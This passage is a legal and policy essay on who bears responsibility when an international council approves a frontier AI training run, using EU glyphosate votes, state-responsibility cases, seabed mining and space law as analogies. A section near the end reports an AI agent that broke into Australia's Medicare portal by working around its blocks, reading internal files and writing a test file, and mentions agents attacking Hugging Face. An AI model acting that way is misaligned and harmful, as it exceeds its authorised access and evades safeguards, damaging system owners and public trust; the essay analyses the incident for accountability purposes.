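Who decided depends on why the agency was silent. An official who read the file, thought the run was safe and let the deadline pass has approved it just as if she had signed a letter. If she had doubts but wanted to avoid a quarrel with A, she is responsible for approving a run she thought unsafe. If nobody opened the file, nobody judged the run safe, and someone is responsible for failing to look. That may be the official who had the file, or a director who gave her 300 others. States that kept the agency short of staff also contributed. Outsiders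 see the same silence in every case, and the agency's duty of confidentiality would make it harder for them to learn the reason.

The rule does prevent a different evasion. If silence meant refusal, the agency could block a project by never replying, and nobody would have to defend the decision. Applicants have good reason to fear this. *Reform of the Comitology Regulation*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mańko, 2021), reports that in 2016 the European Ombudsman found unjustified delays to 20 applications for genetically modified products.

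The draft treaty doesn't limit extensions, so it can't guarantee a quick answer, but it does require somebody to send a notice to get more time. A delay can therefore be traced to someone, but an approval may not be. That seems backwards for a dangerous project. The arrangement is easier to defend for the runs the draft applies it to, which are far smaller than today's frontier runs and which the agency can still pause later.

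### How the EU approves crops and weedkillers

The European Union has decades of experience with approvals involving many governments. When a company wants to sell a genetically modified crop, the European Commission drafts a decision and submits it to a committee with one representative from each member state. Officials call this system comitology. The committee needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of the states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

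| Committee's vote | Effect on the Commission |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | It must adopt the decision |
| Qualified majority against | It can't adopt the decision as drafted |
| Neither, which counts as "no opinion" | On health and safety, the decision goes to an appeal committee |

More senior representatives of the same governments sit on the appeal committee and vote under the same rule. If they produce no opinion either, the Commission may adopt its draft. A government that abstains still counts towards the total number of states and the total population, so abstaining makes it harder to reach a majority in either direction.

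Deadlocks are rare overall but concentrated in the most controversial subjects. In 2015 the committees gave 1,726 opinions, and only about 2 per cent of cases ended in no opinion, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). By then, no vote on authorising a genetically modified organism had produced a qualified majority for or against, even on appeal.

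From 2011 to 2018 the appeal committee considered 86 drafts on all subjects. It reached no opinion on 79 of them, supported four and rejected three. The Commission then adopted most of the deadlocked drafts. The total in Mańko's table is 67, but the yearly figures add up to 77.

The Commission can't avoid the decision by waiting. Applicants have a right to an answer within a reasonable time, and in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission for letting an application from the seed company Pioneer lapse after a deadlock. That judgment applied rules from before 2011, which required the Commission to adopt its draft after a deadlock. Under the current rules it must still decide, but it is free to refuse. A report by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee nevertheless claimed that legal pressure leaves the Commission no real choice but to approve.

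### The glyphosate votes

Farmers use glyphosate all over the world, but governments disagree about whether it is safe. In the summer of 2016, EU governments could not reach a majority for or against keeping it on the market. The Commission extended the approval without their support.

A committee vote on 9 November 2017 also failed to produce a majority, with Germany among the states that abstained. On 27 November the appeal committee voted on a five-year renewal. Eighteen states supported it, nine opposed it and Portugal abstained. The supporters represented 65.7 per cent of the EU's population, barely over the threshold, and would have fallen well short without Germany.

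German coalitions usually abstain in EU votes when their ministers disagree. This time the agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, voted yes although the environment minister objected. He said he had taken the decision himself, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him for departing from the government's agreed position. He had to explain his vote because it was both decisive and public.

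President Macron, whose government had voted against the renewal, promised to ban glyphosate in France within three years. France had abandoned the idea of a national ban by 2023, according to *I very much regret this*, an article by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops.

Near the end of the five years, the EU's food safety agency had not finished its new assessment, so the Commission proposed a one-year extension. France and Germany abstained in October 2022, as Agence Europe's *Glyphosate, European Commission calls on Member States* reported. The Commission asked the states that had abstained or voted no to reconsider. In November the appeal committee deadlocked too, and the Commission extended the approval alone, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*.

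The next proposal was to renew glyphosate's approval for ten years. The food safety agency had found no critical area of concern, and the EU's chemicals agency had concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a cause of cancer. On 16 November 2023 the appeal committee deadlocked again. The same day, the European Commission's *Commission Daily News* (2023) announced that the Commission now had to decide before the approval expired on 15 December. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years.

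Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Bulgaria and Malta abstained. The other 17 states voted in favour. They made up 63 per cent of the members, enough for the first half of the test, but on that year's population figures they had only about 42 per cent of the EU's people. Germany, the largest abstaining state, has about 19 per cent, so no abstaining state could have produced a majority by switching its vote alone.

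By Braham and van Hees's test, the abstaining governments still share responsibility for the renewal. A qualified majority against it would have stopped it, their abstentions helped prevent one, and they could have voted no. Even if all seven had voted no, they would not have blocked the renewal while 17 states supported it. They might have influenced the Commission, though, because under the regulation it should avoid going against any "predominant position" in the appeal committee. Ten opposing states with 58 per cent of the population might have come close to such a position.

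Governments also kept some control over glyphosate after the EU renewed its approval. The EU approves the active ingredient, and each state decides whether to authorise the products that contain it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. Germany's agriculture minister said he regretted the renewal and would use the national leeway to get glyphosate off the German market. But this leeway is limited. Luxembourg banned glyphosate products from 2021, and its own courts overturned the ban in 2023. National ministers who blame Brussels for glyphosate are therefore partly right, but they can't claim they had no part in the decision.

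### The dispute over abstention

Commission President Juncker complained in September 2016 that governments forced the Commission to decide on glyphosate because they could not agree among themselves. He promised to change the rules "because that is not democracy". The following February the European Commission proposed four changes to the appeal procedure:

- abstentions would no longer count in calculating the majority;
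- the Commission could call a second meeting, with ministers in place of officials;
- it could ask the Council, where national ministers meet, for a non-binding opinion;
- the EU would publish how each state had voted.

Under the first change, the committee would have approved the renewal in 2023, because 17 of the 20 states that voted yes or no were in favour, and they had about 93 per cent of the 20 states' combined population. The Commission would then have been obliged to adopt the renewal. Farmers could have used the same product for the same ten years, but those 17 governments would have made the decision.

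Abstaining can be an honest way to vote. In 2023, France wanted a seven-year renewal but could vote only for or against ten years. When the parties in a coalition disagree, a vote either way would misrepresent part of the government. The rules also let the Commission act unless a qualified majority opposes it, so a government without a firm view can reasonably leave the choice to the Commission, which has studied the application.

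None of this is a reason to keep the public from knowing how its government voted. The procedural rules kept each state's vote confidential, though journalists often found out. A government can easily explain its position if it wants to. A week before the 2023 appeal vote, the Irish agriculture department told parliament in a written answer that Ireland had supported the renewal in October because of the two agencies' detailed assessments (Oireachtas, 2023).

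When governments discussed the reform in 2018, most opposed it. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency progress report* (2018) records that they thought meetings of ministers would interfere with national political structures, and that asking the Council for an opinion would upset the balance between EU institutions. Most also opposed the new way of counting votes. Many liked more openness but wanted to achieve it differently, and others were reluctant. Fifteen states pointed out that the Commission itself had recently said the system worked well.

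Some of their objections had merit. Mańko calculates that ignoring abstentions could let eight of the 27 states decide a matter for the whole EU, if only 14 voted and those eight had a large enough combined population. The lower house of the Czech parliament warned that publishing the votes would politicise the committee. But weedkillers and modified crops were already political, and keeping the votes secret mostly spared governments from having to defend how they voted.

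Academic lawyers also disagreed about who was avoiding responsibility. Verfassungsblog's *No More Blame Game* (2017) defended the Commission for refusing to take sole blame for unpopular decisions that governments had helped to make. European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) argued that the Commission was more interested in shifting political blame than in democracy. Both may be right, since the Commission could have been trying to shift blame that governments should have shared.

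In December 2020 the European Parliament voted to go further and make governments give reasons for their votes, abstentions and absences. It also voted, by 450 to 224, to treat a deadlock on health and safety as a refusal. Abstaining would then have helped keep products off the market, and governments that wanted them would have had to vote for them openly. Farming and biotechnology groups had complained that the reform would make approvals more complex and less predictable.

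In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposed reform because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Meanwhile, the EU's courts have begun to require the Commission to disclose, on request, the positions individual states took in committee, as European Law Blog noted.

Abstention would have the opposite effect in the example's AI council. The project needs ten votes in favour, so an abstention counts the same as a no, and there is no Commission to decide after a deadlock. Six abstentions would stop A's project even if the other nine members supported it. No government would have voted against the project, and each of the six could say it was merely not ready to approve it.

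## What the developer's government still owes in law after approval

If the approved system damages public services in B, B's government can seek compensation by suing the company in a national court or by making a claim against A's government under international law. The claim against A's government faces an obstacle whether or not the council approved the system, because A's government neither trained nor ran it.

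### Whose act it was

States act through their organs, such as ministries, courts and armies, and a private company isn't one of them. Attribution is the legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular state. In a draft from the 1970s, legal experts working for the United Nations wrote that, by default, what people do in a private capacity is not an act of the state, although the state may be responsible if its officials should have prevented or punished it and failed to.

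The final text, the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), lists the exceptions instead. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The articles are not a treaty, but courts accept many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding.

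Courts apply both exceptions strictly. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this support did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in which they happened. Licensing a company's training run gives a government far less control over the company than the United States had over the contras.

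Article 11 is modelled on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed it and kept it going. For Article 11 to apply to A, its ministers would have to do something comparable, such as defending the damage in B and letting the system continue. Having praised the project at its launch would not be enough.

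So neither A's licence nor the council's approval makes the company's act an act of A. This changes if A's government runs the system itself, for example in its armed forces. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for reading the 2001 articles so that a state is responsible for the AI agents it deploys, without giving the agents legal personality. The article does not cover agents that private companies deploy. For those, B has to show that A's government itself did something wrong.

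### The duty to take care

International law required governments to restrain dangerous private activity long before computers existed. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the American border. The United States and Canada went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". Canada had already agreed to pay for past damage, so its liability was tested less than the case's fame suggests.

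In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said every state has a duty not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against the rights of others.

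The Pulp Mills case of 2010 resembles the example more closely, because an international body was involved. Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A treaty required it to inform a joint river commission first, and it hadn't done so in time. The Court found that Uruguay had broken this procedural duty, but did not find that it had failed to take proper care against pollution. Argentina got a declaration of the procedural breach, and the one mill that had been built stayed open. A government can therefore take care against harm and still break its duty to an international body. It should also be possible for a government to follow the procedure perfectly and supervise the company badly.

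In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, drew these cases together in an advisory opinion on climate change. The court described due diligence as a standard of conduct with several elements, which the table applies to A's government by analogy.

| Element of due diligence | What it might require of A's government |
|---|---|
| A national system of rules and enforcement | Inspect the company and enforce its licence |
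| Scientific information | Look for evidence of how the system could fail |
| Current standards, binding or not | Follow accepted testing practice and the council's guidance |
| Risk assessment | Assess possible harm abroad before training starts |
| Notification and consultation | Warn B, if its help is needed to choose precautions |
| The state's own capabilities | Do more if it has more money and expertise |

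The care a state must take rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. Scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a state that disregards plausible signs of danger. Both points would count strongly against a frontier developer's host state, which is likely to be rich and well informed.

Some governments had argued before the Court that they could not be held responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so the emissions need not be attributed to it. Granting a licence is also an act of government, even when the licensed work is private, and the Court included the granting of fossil fuel exploration licences among the acts that may put a state in breach.

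The Court also said that when several states contribute to the damage, an injured state may claim against any state that broke its own duty, without having to pursue them all. The existence of other causes doesn't release a responsible state from paying, though a court may divide the damage between the states. Compensation still requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage, and the Court refused to presume one. That link should be easier to prove when a particular AI system has shut down a hospital than when a heatwave has caused the damage.

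The council's 14 other members are in a different position from A because due diligence concerns activities under a state's own jurisdiction or control, and the company operates under A's. The other members' votes may make them morally responsible for the approval, but B would struggle to show that they failed to exercise due diligence, because they had no power to regulate the company.

A would have some room to dispute this. The opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment. Governments disagree about whether the same duty covers harm done through computers. France and Germany have said it does, while the United States and Britain have said they see too little state practice to establish such a rule. UN members have agreed only on a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber activity. Washington's doubts matter a good deal because several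 of the leading developers are American. They would carry less weight if the system had caused an explosion or released a pathogen, because physical damage is much closer to what happened at Trail.

### Whether approval discharges the duty

A's lawyers could offer the council's approval as evidence of care. It would often be good evidence, because outside experts would have looked at the project and A would have followed an international procedure that many governments accepted.

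The International Court of Justice's climate opinion suggests how far approval would go towards meeting the government's legal duties. According to the court, a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties probably also complies, in substance, with its customary duty to prevent harm. But complying with the treaties doesn't by itself fulfil the customary duty, because treaty and customary duties have separate legal sources and don't necessarily overlap.

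There are practical reasons for keeping them separate. Suppose the council approves the project in January on the evidence then available, and in March the company finds that the half-trained system can break into hospital networks. Due diligence can become stricter as knowledge improves, so A's government has to react in March, whether or not the treaty requires it to return to the council. The government also has to check that the company runs the tests it promised.

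States could instead agree by treaty that they owe one another nothing for approved projects, and that special rule would prevail between them. But the Court looked for such a rule in the climate treaties, including the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage, and found no clear intention to displace the ordinary law. A treaty that did not address liability would probably leave A's duties as they were. In any case, the treaty's members could not waive B's rights if B had never joined.

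### Sponsors on the deep seabed

Deep-sea mining has an approval system much like the one in the example. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A company needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

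Nauru, a Pacific island state of around 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but worried that it could never pay for a serious accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states owe. The tribunal's seabed chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

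The chamber said that a sponsor must "do the utmost" to make the company follow the rules, but does not guarantee that it will. This takes laws and administrative measures, and a contract between the state and the company isn't enough. The sponsor also has duties that don't depend on the company's behaviour:

- to assist the Authority in controlling the mining;
- to apply a precautionary approach and the best environmental practices;
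- to make sure the company can afford to obey emergency orders, or else help the Authority to carry them out;
- to let victims of pollution seek compensation in its courts.

The Authority's approval removes none of these duties. A state does not have to sponsor a company just because the company is registered there. It takes on the duties by choosing to sponsor, and A's submission of the project would likewise be a deliberate choice.

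During the proceedings, some argued for strict liability, which would make the sponsor pay for any harm the company did, however careful the sponsor had been. The chamber rejected this because the Convention exempts a sponsor that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. The sponsor is liable only for its own failure, and only if the claimant proves that this failure led to the damage. The main liability lies with the company and the Authority, each for its own wrongful acts.

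| What happened | Company | Sponsoring state |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke the rules despite proper supervision | Liable | Not liable |
| The company broke the rules, and poor supervision led to the damage | Liable | Liable for damage the company has not paid for |
| The company broke the rules, and poor supervision made no difference | Liable | Not liable |
| The company caused damage without doing anything wrongful, and supervision was proper | Not liable | Not liable |

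In the first row's case, victims go uncompensated for any damage the company can't pay for. If a hypothetical company with $2 billion in assets and insurance caused $10 billion in damage, and its sponsor had supervised it properly, $8 billion would remain uncovered. The chamber saw this problem and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

The last row may matter more for AI than for mining. Miners can usually tell what a safe method looks like, but an AI developer might follow every approved procedure and still produce a system that behaves in ways nobody predicted. In that case, there may be no wrongful act to answer for. A trust fund could pay the victims, but that would not hold anyone accountable for the approval.

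On formal duties, the opinion supports the view that international authorisation multiplies accountability. The company, the Authority and the sponsoring state each answer for their own failures, and the involvement of one doesn't cancel the duties of another. In practice, no victim has yet tried to collect compensation. When the chamber wrote, nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, and the Authority had issued rules only for prospecting and exploration.

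The chamber held developing countries that sponsor companies to the same basic duties as rich ones, because otherwise companies would set up subsidiaries in whichever state required the least of them. An AI developer could similarly move its legal home to a state with a friendly government and no testers. Under the seabed rules, if another state or its nationals still controlled the company, that state would also have to sponsor it, and the two states would generally be jointly liable for the whole.

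### The American route around the Authority

The United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters (Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues these permits under a 1980 American statute, and they take the place of the international contract.

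The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, submitted the first combined application for exploration and commercial mining. Nauru and Tonga had sponsored other subsidiaries of the firm to explore under contracts with the Authority. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) puts the area at about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, with an estimated 619 million tonnes of mineral-bearing nodules. In August the application still needed certification and an environmental review. On 9 November the company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

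This suggests that international authorisation may not constrain the host government in the example. A government that dislikes the international body can create its own approval procedure, and a company with access to both systems can choose between them. The United States did not have to defy a refusal or withdraw from anything.

The American government still faces scrutiny even though it went outside the Authority. In September conservation groups sued NOAA in Honolulu over its certification of a separate exploration application from the same company. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) presents the plaintiffs' claim that the agency withheld documents the statute required it to publish. The court may disagree, but the case at least gives it an opportunity to make the agency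 explain itself. However, it is an American court applying American law, and Pacific islanders have no say in it.

Customary duties also apply to states outside a treaty. In the climate opinion, the Court said that a non-party that doesn't cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. A government that left an AI treaty would therefore no longer be subject to the council, but it would lose its best evidence that it had taken care.

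### States that answer for private rockets

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which states must authorise and continually supervise. The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for private business. They agreed to allow companies on condition that governments took responsibility for them.

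Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty treats a company's act as the state's own or makes the state guarantee that the company behaves lawfully. Either way, a government can't defend itself merely by showing that it licensed the company carefully. If SpaceX broke the treaty, the United States would be responsible for the breach much as it would be for one by NASA.

A second treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, goes further for accidents. A state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The case is a weak precedent for private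 operators because the satellite belonged to a government and the two sides settled without a court.

Under an AI treaty with rules like these, A could not use the council's approval as a defence. B would need to show only that the system came from A and caused the damage. This would fill the gap left by the seabed rules and give A's treasury a reason to take an interest in the company's tests. A's government would find this liability hard to accept. In the 1960s governments were accepting liability for an industry that barely existed, whereas frontier AI companies are already large and causing incidents.

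### The case for approval as a legal shield

A's lawyers would find their best precedent in a case from Kosovo. In March 2000, some boys playing near Mitrovica found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. French troops commanded the area as part of KFOR, an international force that the UN Security Council had authorised. Gadaf's father complained to the European Court of Human Rights that France had neither marked nor cleared the bombs. The Court joined his case with that of Ruzhdi Saramati, whom KFOR had detained for months without trial.

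In 2007 the Court rejected both cases. It held that the UN's civilian mission was responsible for mine clearance, and that KFOR had detained Saramati under powers delegated by the Security Council, which kept "ultimate authority and control". The Court therefore attributed the conduct in both cases to the UN. It could not review that conduct because the UN isn't a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

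Applied to AI, the argument would run as follows:

1. Nobody may train the system unless the council approves, and the council can halt the run.
2. The council therefore has ultimate authority over the project.
3. Conduct under an organisation's ultimate authority is the organisation's conduct.
4. So A's government doesn't answer for it.

If a court accepted this, the victims would be left with a claim against a body that they probably couldn't sue.

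The third step is the weakest, and it is the one that Behrami and Saramati seems to support. KFOR's soldiers were using powers that the Security Council had delegated to them. A company that trains a model for profit, by contrast, uses its own freedom, and the council merely stops forbidding the training. The International Law Commission, which drafted the 2001 articles, also prefers to ask who had effective control over the particular conduct. The council would rarely have that control, since A's officials are the ones who can inspect the company and order it to stop.

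A state has another defence when it only carries out duties of membership in an organisation that protects rights at an equivalent level. The European Court of Human Rights presumes that such a state respects the Convention, unless a claimant shows that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". The court applied this presumption in 2005, when it upheld Ireland's 1993 impoundment of a plane that a Turkish company, Bosphorus Airways, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. European Community rules implementing UN sanctions had required Ireland to impound it.

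The presumption covers only what the organisation obliges a state to do. In 2011 the same court applied this limit to Belgium, which had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece under EU rules. Those rules allowed Belgium to examine his claim itself, so the court held it responsible for choosing to send him back. In the example, A is free to stop the project after the council approves it, so A would also have difficulty relying on the presumption.

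### Why the shield usually fails

Britain made the Kosovo argument after holding Hilal Al-Jedda without charge in Basra for more than three years. It said a Security Council resolution had authorised its forces to intern people in Iraq, so the UN was responsible. In 2011 the European Court found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the British troops. The resolution authorised internment but didn't require it, and the Court would not assume that the Security Council meant states to violate human rights unless it clearly said so. If an AI council permits a project without ordering it, A has an even weaker defence.

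Dutch courts went further and accepted that two parties can be responsible for the same act. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers under UN command made Muhamed Nuhanović and his father leave their compound near Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces killed both men. In 2013 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the Dutch state responsible because the state had effective control over the decision. The court added that its ruling did not rule out also attributing the act to the UN.

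A later judgment shows that a state with that responsibility may owe only a small share of the losses. In 2019 the same court considered about 350 other men whom the peacekeepers had not allowed to stay in the compound. It estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if they had stayed, and made the state liable for 10 per cent of their relatives' losses. If a court applied this approach to AI, and A skipped an inspection that would have had a 10 per cent chance of preventing $10 billion of damage, A would owe $1 billion. If the court instead required proof that the inspection would probably have prevented the damage, A would owe nothing.

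Even a direct order from the Security Council may not remove all of a state's own duties. The Council listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as a finance official of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services, and its resolution required states to freeze and hand over the assets of people on the list. Switzerland's courts refused to review the listing. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they should at least have checked that it wasn't arbitrary, since nothing in the resolution expressly forbade this. By analogy, if the treaty obliged A to let approved projects proceed, A's courts might still have to check that the approval wasn't arbitrary.

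These judgments come from Europe, and most concern the European Convention on Human Rights, which doesn't bind the United States or China. The Convention also gives little protection to people in B. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over the effects of those countries' emissions, because the applicants were not within their jurisdiction. If A is a European state, patients in its own hospitals would have a better chance of bringing a claim.

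A government might also try to use the council to avoid its own obligations. Article 61 of the Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, which the International Law Commission completed in 2011, addresses this. A member state is responsible if it takes advantage of the organisation's powers to avoid an obligation, by causing the organisation to do something that would have breached that obligation had the state done it. The state is responsible even if the organisation broke no law.

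Suppose A already owes B an assessment of cross-border risks and, to avoid doing one, A's ministers persuade the council to approve the project without it. That might fall under Article 61, but B would have to prove that the ministers intended to avoid the assessment and that A caused the approval, even though A cast only one of at least ten votes. Under the same articles, voting according to the organisation's rules doesn't normally make a member responsible for assisting in the organisation's wrong. These articles, like those of 2001, are not a treaty, and courts have had little occasion to apply Article 61.

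B's larger problem would be finding a court that could hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has none in force. Unless the AI treaty provided for a court or arbitration, A could owe B compensation without ever having to answer the claim in a legal proceeding.

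### The Medicare break-in

These rules can be applied to a real case from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into the Australian Medicare portal. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. Information Age, citing an email from OpenAI, reported that the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

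Accountability for the breach of Australia's government health portal was almost entirely a matter between OpenAI and Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive and promised to examine why Australia's systems had missed the breach. A taskforce considered whether the law was fit for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, Information Age reported. Australia is not known to have made any legal claim against the United States.

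Such a claim would probably have failed. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the American government instructed the company's agent or adopted the break-in afterwards. The remaining basis for a claim is due diligence, which Washington doesn't accept as a binding rule for cyber activity. The harm was also slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", which would have made it harder to convince a tribunal that the injury was serious.

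The American government could hardly have known about the incident in time either, since OpenAI only recorded it in August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Australia would have had to argue that the United States should already have had rules for unreleased agents with internet access. That argument became stronger within weeks, when agents from the same company attacked the software platform Hugging Face. A government that let similar tests continue unsupervised after July would find it harder to say it could not have foreseen the risk.

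If an international council had approved OpenAI's training run beforehand, including the evaluations done during development, the break-in would still have been OpenAI's act. The American government could have cited the approval as evidence of care, but its own application might have weakened its case. If the application had described an agent that would search the internet without the usual safeguards, it would have proved that officials knew about the risk in advance.

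A condition in the approval could have helped Australia more than the general duty of care. If the United States had promised to keep evaluation agents off foreign government systems unless those governments agreed, Australia could have relied on that promise without showing serious harm. Under the law of state responsibility, a breach can exist without damage, although compensation requires damage. Australia would likely have obtained a formal finding against the United States or an apology, much as Argentina obtained a declaration over the pulp mills.

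A reporting rule would have made a more immediate difference. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August and emailed Australia on 10 September. If it had been required to warn the affected state within 72 hours, it would have told Australia at least 26 days sooner. The rule would not have sped up detection, because OpenAI had not noticed the break-in before its review.

If Australia had sat on the council and voted for the training run, its vote would have had little legal effect, though OpenAI's defenders would surely have mentioned it. A state's consent excuses only the conduct it consented to, and approving a model's training does not permit the model to break into a health ministry's website.

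## Where responsibility moves: the authorising body and the publics it answers to

If the approved system damages hospitals in B, the victims may want to hold the council responsible, because its job was to judge this kind of risk. But moving responsibility to the council preserves accountability only if somebody can make the council answer. *The Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Begemann, 2016) investigates the common fear that states can do harm through an international organisation, and that afterwards nobody can effectively hold either the organisation or its members to account.

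Grant and Keohane think organisations such as the World Bank are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. They argue that the Bank answers to the governments that gave it its powers, which supervise it closely, even though critics complain that it doesn't answer to the poor people its projects affect.

### Seven ways to make the council answer

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. All of them could in principle apply to an AI council.

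| Mechanism | Who could use it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The council's director, over its testers and other staff | Discipline or dismiss them |
| Supervisory | The member states | Replace the director or narrow the council's powers |
| Fiscal | The governments that pay for it | Withhold money |
| Legal | Courts, when somebody sues | Annul a decision or award compensation |
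| Market | Customers, insurers and investors who rely on its approvals | Stop treating approval as a sign of safety |
| Peer | National testing institutes and other international bodies | Publish conflicting results or stop cooperating |
| Public reputational | Journalists, campaigners and the public anywhere | Damage its good name |

Hierarchical accountability works only inside the organisation, so it would matter less than it seems. The director could dismiss a careless tester but not the 15 delegates who voted for the project, since each delegate works for a government.

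Supervision by member states can be severe. In 2002 the United States led a campaign against José Bustani, the head of the international organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Washington accused him of mismanagement, while he said it disliked his efforts to bring Iraq under inspection. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The next year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his lost salary and €50,000. The director of an AI council would know from this case that she could lose her job for offending a powerful member.

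Funding gives the same governments a second way to influence the council. The United States is supposed to pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and has several times held back part of its dues. If A paid a similar share of the council's costs, it could withhold money, leave the council without enough testers, and then complain that the council was slow. B's government could use these two mechanisms only if it belonged to the council and had money or allies there. Grant and Keohane argue more generally that accountability runs mainly to powerful states, whose publics are not much involved.

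The last three mechanisms are open to more people but have less force. An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital that relied on the council's approval, but the council sells nothing, so it would lose no income. Britain's AI Security Institute could repeat the council's tests and publish different results, if the company gave it the model. Such checks sometimes settle disputes. In 1995 the campaign group Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell wanted to sink held 5,000 tons of oil, and an independent certifier broadly confirmed Shell's far lower figure. The correction damaged Greenpeace because it needed donors and credibility, whereas a council with a legal monopoly on approvals could keep its powers even with a poor reputation.

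None of these six mechanisms would require the council to do anything for a patient in B, though a court might if it could hear the case.

### When the council's own approval is unlawful

The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations also cover organisations that act through their members. Under Article 17, an organisation is responsible if it gets around one of its own obligations by authorising a member to do something that would be unlawful for the organisation itself, and the member does it because of that authorisation. This applies even if the member broke no law of its own. Article 61 covers the reverse case, in which a member state uses the organisation to avoid its own obligations.

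Suppose the council has promised B, which is not a member, never to test AI systems against B's hospital networks. It then authorises A to run such a test. A made no such promise, so it may not have broken any obligation to B. The council would still be responsible, because it used A to do what it had promised not to do. In its commentary, the Commission expects evasion to be most likely when a treaty between an organisation and an outsider doesn't bind the organisation's members.

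The approval in the main example fits the rule badly. B's lawyers would have to establish four things:

- The council had an obligation to B that it would have breached by doing the authorised act itself.
- The council meant to get around that obligation.
- The council authorised an act of A's government, and not only an act of the company.
- A's government acted because of the approval.

The last is probably the easiest, because the treaty forbade the project unless it was approved. But the Commission wants a court to examine what part the authorisation really played, and excludes unreasonable reliance on an outdated authorisation.

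Identifying an international organisation's obligations is harder. The legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas points out that the charters of the UN, the IMF and the World Trade Organization do not clearly impose the duties that many commentators think bind them, such as taking precautions against environmental harm. These organisations have not joined the treaties that contain such duties either. If the duties do bind them, they must have another source, and she considers customary law and general principles of law. A new AI council would start in the same position unless its treaty listed its duties to outsiders.

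Intention is probably the hardest element to prove. According to the commentary, "circumvention" implies that the organisation meant to exploit its members' separate legal identity. Article 17 therefore does not cover carelessness, the most likely failure, as when a council misreads the test results or never opens the file.

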